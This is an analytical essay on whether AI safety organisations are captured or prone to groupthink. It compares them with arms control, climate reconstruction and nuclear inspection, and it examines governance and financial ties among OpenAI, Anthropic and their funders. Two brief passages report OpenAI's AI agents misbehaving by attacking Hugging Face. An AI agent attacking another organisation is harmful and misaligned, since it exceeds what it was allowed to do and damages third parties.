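When twenty organisations agree, it is tempting to count twenty pieces of evidence. But if they all rely on the same measurement by METR, a mistake in it will mislead all of them. A standard formula in statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of agreement. For n equally accurate sources, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

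where r is the correlation between any two sources' errors. When r is 0, their mistakes are unrelated and every opinion counts in full. When r is 1, they all make the same mistake and together count as one.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the truth. If one estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. Errors with correlation r cancel out less, which raises the variance to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

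| Organisations that agree | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If the errors of twenty organisations have a correlation of 0.5, their views count as about 1.9 independent opinions, and adding another eighty such organisations makes almost no difference. A single organisation with unrelated errors would add a whole opinion, if readers gave it the right weight. Experts who want outsiders to trust their field's conclusions therefore gain more from one competent check by people with no ties to the field than from many new groups that its own members train and fund.

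These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the value of r for AI safety organisations, and it is hard to measure because that requires knowing how wrong each organisation was. Researchers could estimate it from forecasts whose outcomes are now known, but not yet for questions such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Real organisations also differ in accuracy, and some pairs have much more in common than others.

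The correlation, r, measures how closely sources' errors are related, not how much the sources agree. A hundred laboratories will agree on the boiling point of water because they are all right, even if their small errors are unrelated. We can't infer r from a common funder, because two groups with the same donor may use different data and methods. Groups with different donors may also copy the same mistake from one paper. The formula applies to critics too. Sacks took his account of the donors from Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research, so he and Weiss-Blatt don't count as separate sources on the funding.

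### Six observable tests

Some of the following tests are mainly for capture and others mainly for groupthink. All work best as comparisons, either between people with ties and people without them or between AI safety and other specialist fields.

- Outcomes against the funder's interest: Do organisations publish findings or support rules that would seriously harm a donor or a lab they work with? Mild criticism is weak evidence, because it costs the lab little and may make the critic look independent. A finding that delayed a profitable model would count for much more.
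- Alternative funding: Could an organisation survive if its largest donor left, and do groups with different sources of money reach similar conclusions? An organisation with somewhere else to go can afford to annoy its funder. New donors add less protection if they take advice from the same grantmakers.
- Outside replication: Have competent people from outside the circle repeated the main results, preferably with their own data and methods? Agreement among people who share a dataset doesn't meet this test. If a lab's secrecy prevents replication, the result stays unconfirmed even when everyone involved is honest.
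- Uptake of criticism: Can an outsider point to a forecast, method or policy that changed because of an objection? Polite replies and published debates are not enough. Nor does a refusal to change always count against the field, since some objections are wrong, but it should give reasons that the critic could answer.
- Cost of dissent: What happened afterwards to the grants, jobs and invitations of people who disagreed? Public cases leave out everyone who decided not to speak, so anonymous surveys would help to show whether private opinions differ from public ones.
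- Power to publish: Who decides what an evaluator may release, and when? A contract that lets a lab remove trade secrets is less worrying than one that lets it block a conclusion. The most informative case is a report that the lab wanted to stop and could not.

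## What happened in arms control, climate science and nuclear safety

Small, close-knit groups of experts have advised governments on dangerous technologies before. In the 1960s, a community of American strategists and scientists supplied many of the ideas behind nuclear arms control. A few dozen researchers reconstructed the temperatures of the past thousand years, and a report to Congress suggested that they had been too close to check each other's work. In the United States and Japan, people who had spent their careers in nuclear power oversaw the safety of nuclear plants. These groups differed in who could check their work and who could overrule them.

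### How experts gain influence

The standard account of epistemic communities comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), whose *Introduction* opened a special issue of the journal International Organization. The members of such a community have recognised expertise and may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

- Values that give them a reason to act.
- Causal beliefs, which come from studying what creates the problems in their field and which connect possible policies to results.
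- Notions of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing and confirming knowledge.
- A policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at particular problems, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

AI safety fits this description well, but so does public health. The definition doesn't require the experts to be right, and members set their own standards of evidence, so a community with poor standards could meet all four conditions and never notice its mistakes.

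In Haas's account, experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. Officials who don't understand the technical side of a problem may not know what their country's interests are. They turn to specialists, who give them both facts and an interpretation of the problem. If the specialists then take jobs in ministries and international organisations, their views can become part of how those bodies work.

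Haas recognised limits to this influence. One came from John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. In a footnote, Haas also warned that well-meaning experts can cause serious unintended harm. He cited research on the "cult of the offensive", the belief among European military planners before 1914 that the attacker would have the advantage.

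In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) offered a hypothesis for other researchers to test: the more cohesive an epistemic community is, the more it will probably influence policy. If she is right, cohesion makes it more important for outsiders to check a community's conclusions, because a united group that is wrong will do more damage than a divided one. Cross also argued that such a community keeps its authority only while its policy goals come from its expert knowledge. This helps explain why critics of AI safety work so hard to trace its goals to money or ideology.

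### The strategists behind the missile treaty

Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control appeared in the same special issue as Haas's essay. *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, recommends the study and describes the strategists Adler studied as "in many ways similar to the EA community".

According to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared international understanding of arms control. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one depended on theories and abstract models, which the community supplied. Many of its members worked at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute in California, or at Harvard and MIT. The best known was the economist Thomas Schelling.

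Their most surprising conclusion was that missile defences could make war more likely. If two countries each had 1,000 missiles and one built 200 interceptors, the interceptors would hardly matter against an attack with all 1,000 missiles. But if the country with the interceptors struck first and destroyed 900 of its enemy's missiles, it could hope to stop most of the remaining 100. The defence is therefore most useful to an attacker, and a worried enemy will build more missiles or consider striking first. Both countries would be safer if they agreed to leave themselves open to retaliation.

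The strategists developed these ideas at seminars and a summer study in 1960, then published them in a special issue of the journal Daedalus and in several books. The strategists gained influence under President Kennedy. The engineer Jerome Wiesner became his science adviser, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, hired analysts from RAND. Members of the community also took the argument to Soviet scientists, particularly at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides of the Cold War met privately. The Soviet side was slow to accept it. At a summit in New Jersey in 1967, McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them only two defensive sites.

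Historians who have since worked in the archives doubt that the strategists' theory produced the treaty. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer shows that important members of Richard Nixon's administration supported strict limits without accepting the theory. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 they wanted Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on funding its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

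Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they backed a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had already approved for the United States. When senators later seemed willing to fund more, the two men tried to change the American position, and at one point the Defense Department wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. Other officials, mostly in the State Department and the arms control agency, accepted similar limits because they did believe that missile defences were destabilising. Maurer calls the result a "creative misunderstanding". The Pentagon's side also won a clause that allowed either country to withdraw, and preserved the right to research new defences.

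James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) puts more weight on the Vietnam War. Public opposition to the war had grown into opposition to expensive weapons, which made it hard for Nixon to threaten the Soviet Union with new ones. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress in Vietnam or with China and needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the agreements, but when he presented the agreements to Congress, he borrowed the arms controllers' argument that they reduced the causes of fear. The experts have a smaller role in Cameron's account, since a president can use a theory to explain a decision he made for other reasons.

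A weaker version of Adler's claim is still defensible. Scientists from the arms control community, including Wiesner, campaigned publicly against Safeguard, and the congressional opposition that changed Laird's mind drew partly on their arguments. The community had also written a detailed proposal that officials with quite different aims could agree to. But nobody can say how much of the Senate's resistance was due to the scientists and how much to Vietnam and the cost.

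Even if the strategists had influence, that would not prove they were right. The superpowers avoided nuclear war both before and after the treaty, so the absence of war is weak evidence for any particular theory. The treaty also came with an agreement on offensive missiles. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, argues that this agreement spurred a large build-up of the weapons it did not cover. Schelling himself complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks", according to Cameron.

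Members of the community did disagree vigorously with one another. Donald Brennan, who edited its best-known collection of essays, later became a leading advocate of missile defence and popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to mock his former allies' position. RAND's researchers also gave unwelcome news to their main funder, the Air Force. In the 1950s a team led by Albert Wohlstetter told the Air Force that a surprise attack could destroy its overseas bomber bases, and it changed its plans.

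Like the arms control community, AI safety relies on theory about a catastrophe that has never happened, and sends its members into government. In both fields, the absence of a catastrophe would not show that the experts' advice had prevented one. AI safety experts do have some direct evidence, because researchers can observe AI agents misbehaving, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. But the arms control treaty had to satisfy the experts' opponents, who ran the Pentagon and sat in the Senate, while a voluntary arrangement between a lab and an evaluator it has chosen has to satisfy only those two parties.

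### The Wegman report

The closest precedent for the maps of who knows whom in AI safety is a 2006 report to Congress on climate science. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes had published estimates of past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. They used proxies, natural records such as tree rings, ice cores and corals that reflect the temperature when they formed. Their graph became known as the hockey stick because it showed a slow decline for most of the past thousand years and a steep rise in the twentieth century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, featured it prominently in 2001.

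Two outsiders, the retired mining executive Stephen McIntyre and the economist Ross McKitrick, criticised the statistics. Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas who chaired the House energy committee, wanted someone to check their criticism. Three statisticians, Edward Wegman, David Scott and Yasmin Said, did this without pay and declared no financial interest (Climate Audit's *Wegman report released*, 2006). Wegman later told the committee that his team had not been asked to assess whether global warming was real, according to DeSmog's *Edward J. Wegman*.

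The statistical complaint concerned principal components analysis, a method for condensing many series of measurements into a few common patterns. It gives most weight to series that vary a lot around an average. Researchers normally take the average over a series' full length, but Mann's team used the average for 1902–1980. If a series has variance v around its full average m, and its average for 1902–1980 is c, its variance around c is

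v + (m − c)²

The second term is large for any series whose twentieth-century values differ from its long-run average, so the method gave too much weight to these series, which look like hockey sticks. McIntyre and McKitrick showed that the method could produce a hockey stick even from random numbers.

Wegman, Scott and Said agreed with this criticism in their *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction* (2006). They then looked to co-authorship to explain why other climate scientists had not found the error. They found that at least 43 people had written papers with Mann. Among the 75 most frequently published authors in the field, they found several clusters of regular collaborators, one of which included Mann and some of the best-known researchers. They also compared the proxies in about a dozen temperature studies and found that many studies used the same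 ones.

The Wegman report inferred from this that "'independent studies' may not be as independent as they might appear on the surface", a sentence that Salon (2006) quoted with some mockery. Wegman also described a "self-reinforcing feedback mechanism" within a tightly knit group, according to Climate Audit's *WSJ* (2006). He thought the dispute had become so political that the group's members could hardly change their public positions without losing credibility. The report recommended that people should not write scientific assessments for governments when those assessments judge their own research.

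Barton's supporters welcomed the network analysis. An editorial in The Wall Street Journal, *Hockey Stick Hokum*, called the most published climatologists "insular and close-knit" and argued that this was why it was outsiders who found Mann's mistakes. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists including Mann, noted drily that its writers had been accused at the hearing of belonging to a "tight-knit social network".

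The network could not show whether the temperature estimates were right. The first map consisted of Mann's co-authors, so it was bound to put Mann in the centre. Co-authorship also does not reveal who reviewed a paper, and the statisticians had no records of the anonymous reviewers. Above all, small fields tend to have dense networks whether their results are right or wrong. Suppose that 90% of small fields with correct results are close-knit, as are 95% of those with wrong results. Someone who gives a result a 20% chance of being wrong should raise that to only about 21% after learning that the field is close-knit. These percentages are invented, but the shift will be small whenever close-knit networks are about equally common in both groups.

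The list of shared proxies was better evidence, because studies that use the same tree rings can repeat the same error. It gave researchers a reason to test whether using other records changed the result.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, produced a separate assessment for a different House committee about three weeks before Wegman reported. Its panel, led by the climate scientist Gerald North, agreed that researchers should avoid Mann's way of calculating the average, but found that it had not greatly affected the final graph. The panel also compared his results with evidence from glaciers, boreholes and other proxies. It had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years, less confidence about the years from 900 to 1600, and very little about anything earlier. It called Mann's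 claim about the whole millennium plausible, but was less sure about his claims for a single decade or year.

The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Adventures in social network analysis*, described these conclusions as broadly supportive of Mann's work. That is fair, though the panel was noticeably less certain than Mann had been. North said at Barton's hearing that he did not dispute the statistical criticism, but that a flawed method did not make the conclusion false. According to RealClimate, "absolutely nothing" would have happened to the results if Mann's team had consulted Wegman about the average, because the same tree-ring patterns would have influenced the final graph anyway.

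In 2013 the PAGES 2k Consortium, a group of 78 researchers from 24 countries, used a much larger set of 511 proxy records and also found that recent warming had reversed a long cooling trend. The physicist Richard Muller, who had criticised the hockey stick, led a separate check of modern thermometer records. Some of the funding came from a foundation of Charles Koch, an oil billionaire whose foundations had supported many opponents of climate policy. Muller confirmed the warming that other groups had found, which showed that a sceptic with a sceptical funder could repeat an important part of the field's work, though his study did not test the tree rings.

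Wegman's own network analysis was poorly received. John Mashey, a computer scientist and hostile critic, wrote in a document on DeSmog that the team knew little about network analysis and that one of Barton's staff had supplied much of its source material. According to SourceWatch's *Wegman Report*, Wegman, Said and two colleagues turned the section into a paper for *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis* that questioned climate scientists' patterns of co-authorship. The journal retracted it in 2011 because it contained passages copied from other works, including Wikipedia. USA Today reported that the editor, who knew Wegman, had reviewed the paper himself and accepted it within days.

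The retraction is embarrassing for people who had warned about friendly reviewers, but copied text does not prove the paper's argument wrong. Wegman's statistical criticism also remained correct. Dismissing the whole report because of its authors' conduct would be the same kind of mistake as dismissing the hockey stick because of Mann's friends.

### Nuclear inspectors in the United States and Japan

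After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' shared fear that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which gave well-run companies a strong interest in improving the worst-run one.

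A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends about two weeks at a site, watching operators work and examining records, and then grades the plant. The report isn't public, but at a yearly meeting the companies' chief executives learn how the plants compare. Rees thought embarrassment in front of other chief executives was one of INPO's most effective tools. The industry's insurer also considers the grades, so a poor one can cost money.

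The inspectors were a close-knit group. INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of his colleagues had also served in the nuclear navy under Admiral Hyman Rickover. They had the same training and the same strict ideas about how to run a reactor. In this case their shared background may have made them harsher, because many civilian plants fell short of the navy's standards.

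Pressure from other companies sometimes failed. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's power depended on the NRC, because companies listened to their peers partly to avoid the regulator.

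INPO and the NRC together could still miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. INPO had not discovered the hole. The NRC had allowed the company to postpone an inspection, and its inspector general found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced that decision.

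Japan's nuclear industry also had a peer-review organisation, but the regulator behind it was much weaker. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. Its members included Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist who had warned for years that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and could demand documents.

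In July 2012 the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident called it a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the regulators did not require it to. The regulators had told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of electricity, and in the 1990s had asked them to help write the justification. The companies also lobbied through their trade association to weaken or delay new safety rules.

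These findings come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because they identify the public interest, the weakened policy and the industry's part in weakening it. The commission also found that the regulators knew less than the companies they supervised and depended on them for expertise, so some of the failure may have been incompetence. Kurokawa's foreword to the English edition blamed habits of Japanese culture such as reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that this excused the people who made the decisions.

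In 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist from outside the nuclear industry, told a government panel that a huge tsunami had struck the Fukushima coast in 869, and asked why TEPCO's safety review had ignored it. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that waves could reach more than 15 metres, above the plant's ground level of 10 metres. The company reported the 15-metre estimate to the regulator four days before the 2011 disaster.

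The Fukushima accident alone does not prove that American oversight was better than Japan's, because no American plant has faced a tsunami like that one. The regulators' earlier conduct is stronger evidence. The NRC closed Peach Bottom before anyone was hurt, while the Japanese agency knew of a specific danger for years and did not order TEPCO to act.

### How AI safety compares

| Field | Independent data | Rival funders | Legal authority | Hostile review |
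|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control, 1960s and early 1970s | None on nuclear war | The military, universities and foundations | President and Senate | Strong, from the Pentagon and senators |
| Temperature reconstruction | Many kinds of proxy | Many governments and some sceptical donors | None over the results | Strong, and it found a real error |
| American nuclear plants after 1979 | Separate government inspections | Industry pays INPO; Congress sets the NRC's budget | NRC can close plants | Some, from the NRC and campaigners |
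| Japanese nuclear plants before 2011 | Outside research on tsunamis | Few | Available but rarely used | Weak until after the accident |
| AI safety in 2026 | Some on released models, little on unreleased ones | One dominant donor, plus governments | Limited, and embedded evaluation is voluntary | Frequent criticism but little replication |

People in all these fields worked in small circles, so closeness alone does not predict failure. The four cases suggest that a regulator's willingness to act matters more than who its inspectors are friends with. But four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, and nobody has measured whether some circles were tighter than others.

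In legal authority, AI safety currently looks like INPO without the NRC. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but a company that rejected their advice would not face a regulator able to shut down its work, as Philadelphia Electric did. Amodei's proposal to write embedded evaluation into law would help only if the law also gave someone the power to act on the evaluators' findings. The labs share the fear that made INPO possible, since the attack on Hugging Face showed that one company's failure can cause political trouble for all of them. But American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could admit mistakes to each other without losing customers. The labs have more to lose by being open with each other because they compete for the same customers, investors and researchers.

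Independent data may be the hardest thing to copy from climate science. A researcher who distrusted Mann's tree-ring data could study corals or glacier ice instead, but nobody outside a lab can check a finding about its unreleased AI model without the lab's permission. Outsiders can test models already on sale, so claims about those models are easier to verify than claims about what happens inside the companies.

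Sceptical funders, such as the donors behind Leading the Future, a committee that opposes AI regulation, could pay hostile statisticians to repeat METR's published measurements on public models. McIntyre and McKitrick did their most useful work this way, when they recalculated Mann's results and found a mistake that his colleagues had missed. The Stanford Review and Kevin Bass have mostly traced connections between people and then drawn conclusions about their judgement, as Wegman's team did with Mann's co-authors.

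## Which ties of board, family and investment are documented

The evidence for ties between the labs, funders and nonprofits varies. Some ties appear in a funder's own disclosures or in Anthropic's stock market prospectus, while others rest on news reports. Critics also tend to list past and present ties together, although several of the best-known ones have ended.

In the table, "documented" means one of the parties or an official record confirms the tie. "Reported" means the evidence comes from journalists or other people in the field, and "estimated" means someone calculated a figure without seeing the accounts.

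| Tie | Dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | 2017–2021 | Documented |
| Helen Toner's and Tasha McCauley's links to the movement while on OpenAI's board | Until 2023 | Reported |
| First five Anthropic trustees' links to effective altruist funders | From 2023; one of the five still serves | Membership documented, some links only reported |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei | Engaged by March 2017; current | Documented |
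| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | Since January 2025 | Documented |
| House shared by Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano | 2017; past | Documented |
| Christiano's marriage to Ajeya Cotra | Current in 2023 | Reported |
| Jaan Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's early investments in Anthropic | From 2021 | Reported, sizes not public |
| FTX's stake in Anthropic | 2022–2024; sold | Reported |
| Anthropic shares in Moskovitz's foundation | Since early 2025 | Moskovitz confirms the shares; value estimated |
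| Anthropic shares held by Coefficient Giving itself | None shown | Alleged; its chief executive denies it |

### OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another director. He expected to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy's main aim was to help decide how OpenAI approached safety, and it said that the case for the grant depended on this partnership.

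Open Philanthropy looked for a company that was trying to build transformative AI and employed some of the best researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, based largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed the advisory roles, the shared house and the engagement in two sentences near the end of its write-up.

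Disclosing a tie is a weaker safeguard than recusal, in which the person with the tie takes no part in the decision. Open Philanthropy did not say whether Karnofsky stepped aside when it approved the grant, or which advisers had spoken in favor of OpenAI. It counted the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier. OpenAI was a sensible choice for a funder that wanted influence over a leading lab. But two employees of OpenAI, which stood to gain $30 million, were also advising Open Philanthropy, and the write-up does not show how much their advice counted.

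A participant in a later online discussion said that Sam Altman had offered the board seat as a friendly invitation, not as a condition of the funding, but this account remains unverified. What Karnofsky changed at OpenAI is also hard to establish because board discussions are mostly confidential. He left the board in 2021, the same year that Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found a competitor.

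Two later directors had also worked in the movement's institutions. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then helped build Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined in 2018, also served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

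A director does not represent a former employer simply because she once worked there. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, and both lost their board seats when he returned a few days later. Whatever their reasons, they did not act like directors whose friendships had made them lenient towards the lab.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people outside the company power over its board. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it promised five "financially disinterested" trustees who would eventually choose most of the directors. Anthropic's own board picked the first five after a year-long search. Each had a link to Open Philanthropy or to GiveWell, from which it grew:

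- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, had been the founding director of CSET.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy in seven years, by one online commenter's count.
- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director at GiveWell.
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, had long advised Open Philanthropy.
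- Zachary Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures in the United States, had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, more than half of them as chief of staff.

The commenter who compiled most of these links was surprised to see one funder's network take all the powerful roles. The surprise was fair, because Anthropic also wanted expertise in national security, public policy and social enterprise, and only AI safety expertise was scarce.

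A trustee who owned no Anthropic shares could still have an indirect interest in the company. Moskovitz was then an Anthropic investor, so a trustee whose organisation relied on his grants had some reason not to annoy him. The interest was remote, particularly for Bahl, because Evidence Action's work has nothing to do with AI and a dispute over an Anthropic director would be a poor reason to stop funding it.

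The membership has since changed almost completely. By March 2025 only Bahl, Robinson and Shah were left, according to a pseudonymous forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025). Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined later. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. In October the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs became the fourth current trustee, leaving one seat vacant, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

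Shah, who remains the chair, is the only founding trustee still serving. Fontaine's think tank has taken Open Philanthropy grants for AI work, a looser tie than a career at the funder. Describing the Trust as a group drawn from the effective altruists' circle was fair in 2023 but is now out of date. The selection procedure did not require this change, since existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic and could have kept appointing people they already knew.

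Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's brief service on the Trust raises a more direct conflict of interest. A former justice of California's Supreme Court, he joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. His resignation ended the formal conflict, but Anthropic did not say when the two sides began discussing the job. If Cuéllar took part in the Trust's decisions after those talks began, he was overseeing a company that might soon employ him.

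Trustees are paid but receive no shares. Cory Weinberg of The Information put their pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, citing a person familiar with the matter. The prospectus shows that Shah gets a fixed annual fee as trustee and chair, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A fixed fee does not rise with the share price, so it gives trustees no reason to pursue profit, though it might make someone reluctant to lose the seat. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the trustees' financial benefit from the company's success as "limited", which is more accurate than calling the trustees disinterested.

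The ban on owning shares applies only to the trustees, not to directors. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026 as the Trust's nominee. Financial Express found in the prospectus that a company he owns with his wife had bought almost $10 million of Anthropic shares. His total holding of 176,050 shares was worth about $17 million at the end of the first day's trading. Directors normally own shares in their companies, and many investors prefer that they do. But it means that trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose the majority of a board whose members may have one.

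Anthropic's Trust picks four of the company's seven directors and can block some important decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The article called the Trust opaque because Anthropic had not published the terms that govern it. Four days later the company filed its prospectus, which clarified for investors who can overrule whom. According to Financial Express, the seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

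In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He says employees' votes on such special matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, effective altruists had less power over Anthropic through the Trust than its 2023 membership suggested, and the Trust is a weaker check on the founders than its power to appoint directors implies.

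### Marriage and household

The marriage of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei connects the leadership of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, with that of Anthropic, and both organisations have confirmed parts of the record. The conflict of interest was greatest in the years after 2021, when Karnofsky was still one of Open Philanthropy's leaders and his wife was president of Anthropic, a new company in which she held a founder's stake. Safety grants could affect the company, for example by training people it would hire or by funding research that criticised it.

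Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help shape its safety strategy, a company spokesperson confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025), two reporters at Fortune. He then led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which appeared in February 2026. According to Transformer, the new version recommends that major AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky therefore helped write the terms on which nonprofits, including some that his former organisation funds, might review his wife's company.

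His position is now simpler in one respect, because everyone expects an Anthropic employee to look after Anthropic's interests, whereas a grantmaker is supposed to be impartial among the labs. His former colleagues at Coefficient Giving may still value his opinion, but no public record could show how strong that social tie is.

Open Philanthropy has been more forthcoming about the relationship than Anthropic. It volunteered the engagement in 2017, whereas Anthropic did not announce Karnofsky's hiring, which became public after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Soon afterwards Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and said, "I don't identify with that terminology." burner2 considered this misleading from someone whose husband had co-founded one of the movement's main funders, and thought Anthropic was playing down its connections to protect its reputation. People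 can honestly decline a label that fits their friends and family, so the complaint is stronger against Anthropic, whose links to the movement do not depend on what she calls herself.

Anthropic's stock market listing has since put a public dollar value on part of the tie. The company's prospectus includes Karnofsky's share options and stock units in his wife's holding, according to Financial Express. After selling a small part of it in the offering, she had about 238 million shares. They were worth roughly $23 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, which Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported. If she gives away 80% of that, as she has pledged, more than $4 billion will remain. This personal financial interest is far larger than any salary or trustee's fee in this dispute.

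Paul Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who had a senior role in Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking when he was a trustee and later worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The evidence for the marriage is mostly what others in the field have written. The marriage matters professionally because he was helping to choose a lab's directors while she was helping to decide which safety researchers received money.

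Formal roles overlapped most in 2023. Christiano was on the Trust, Cotra and Karnofsky were at Open Philanthropy, Daniela Amodei was running Anthropic with her brother, and Open Philanthropy's main donor owned shares in Anthropic. Most of these people have since changed jobs, and those who shared a house no longer do. The friendships may well have lasted, but a critic who describes the 2023 arrangements as current is wrong about who can now sign a grant or appoint a director.

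### Early investors in Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz was another major investor. The following year, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested $500 million. As burner2 pointed out, these three men have historically been among effective altruism's largest funders. They were paying for research into the dangers of AI while they, or in Bankman-Fried's case a business he controlled, owned part of a company that built it.

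FTX no longer has a stake in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. The movement's charities received nothing from the sale. FTX's investment is a reason to ask how Anthropic raised its early money, but it cannot influence anyone's judgement of the company today.

Moskovitz gave up personal ownership of his stake in early 2025, according to the Washington Examiner to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. His own statement that his foundation holds the shares is the best evidence that the tie still exists. Berger denies that the shares went to Coefficient Giving, and nobody has produced a filing that contradicts him.

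The value is much less certain. In November 2025 Forbes put it at about $500 million, and it later set an upper limit of 0.8% of the company, according to Protos. Kevin Bass's figure of more than $7.7 billion comes from multiplying that limit by Anthropic's valuation in May 2026:

0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion

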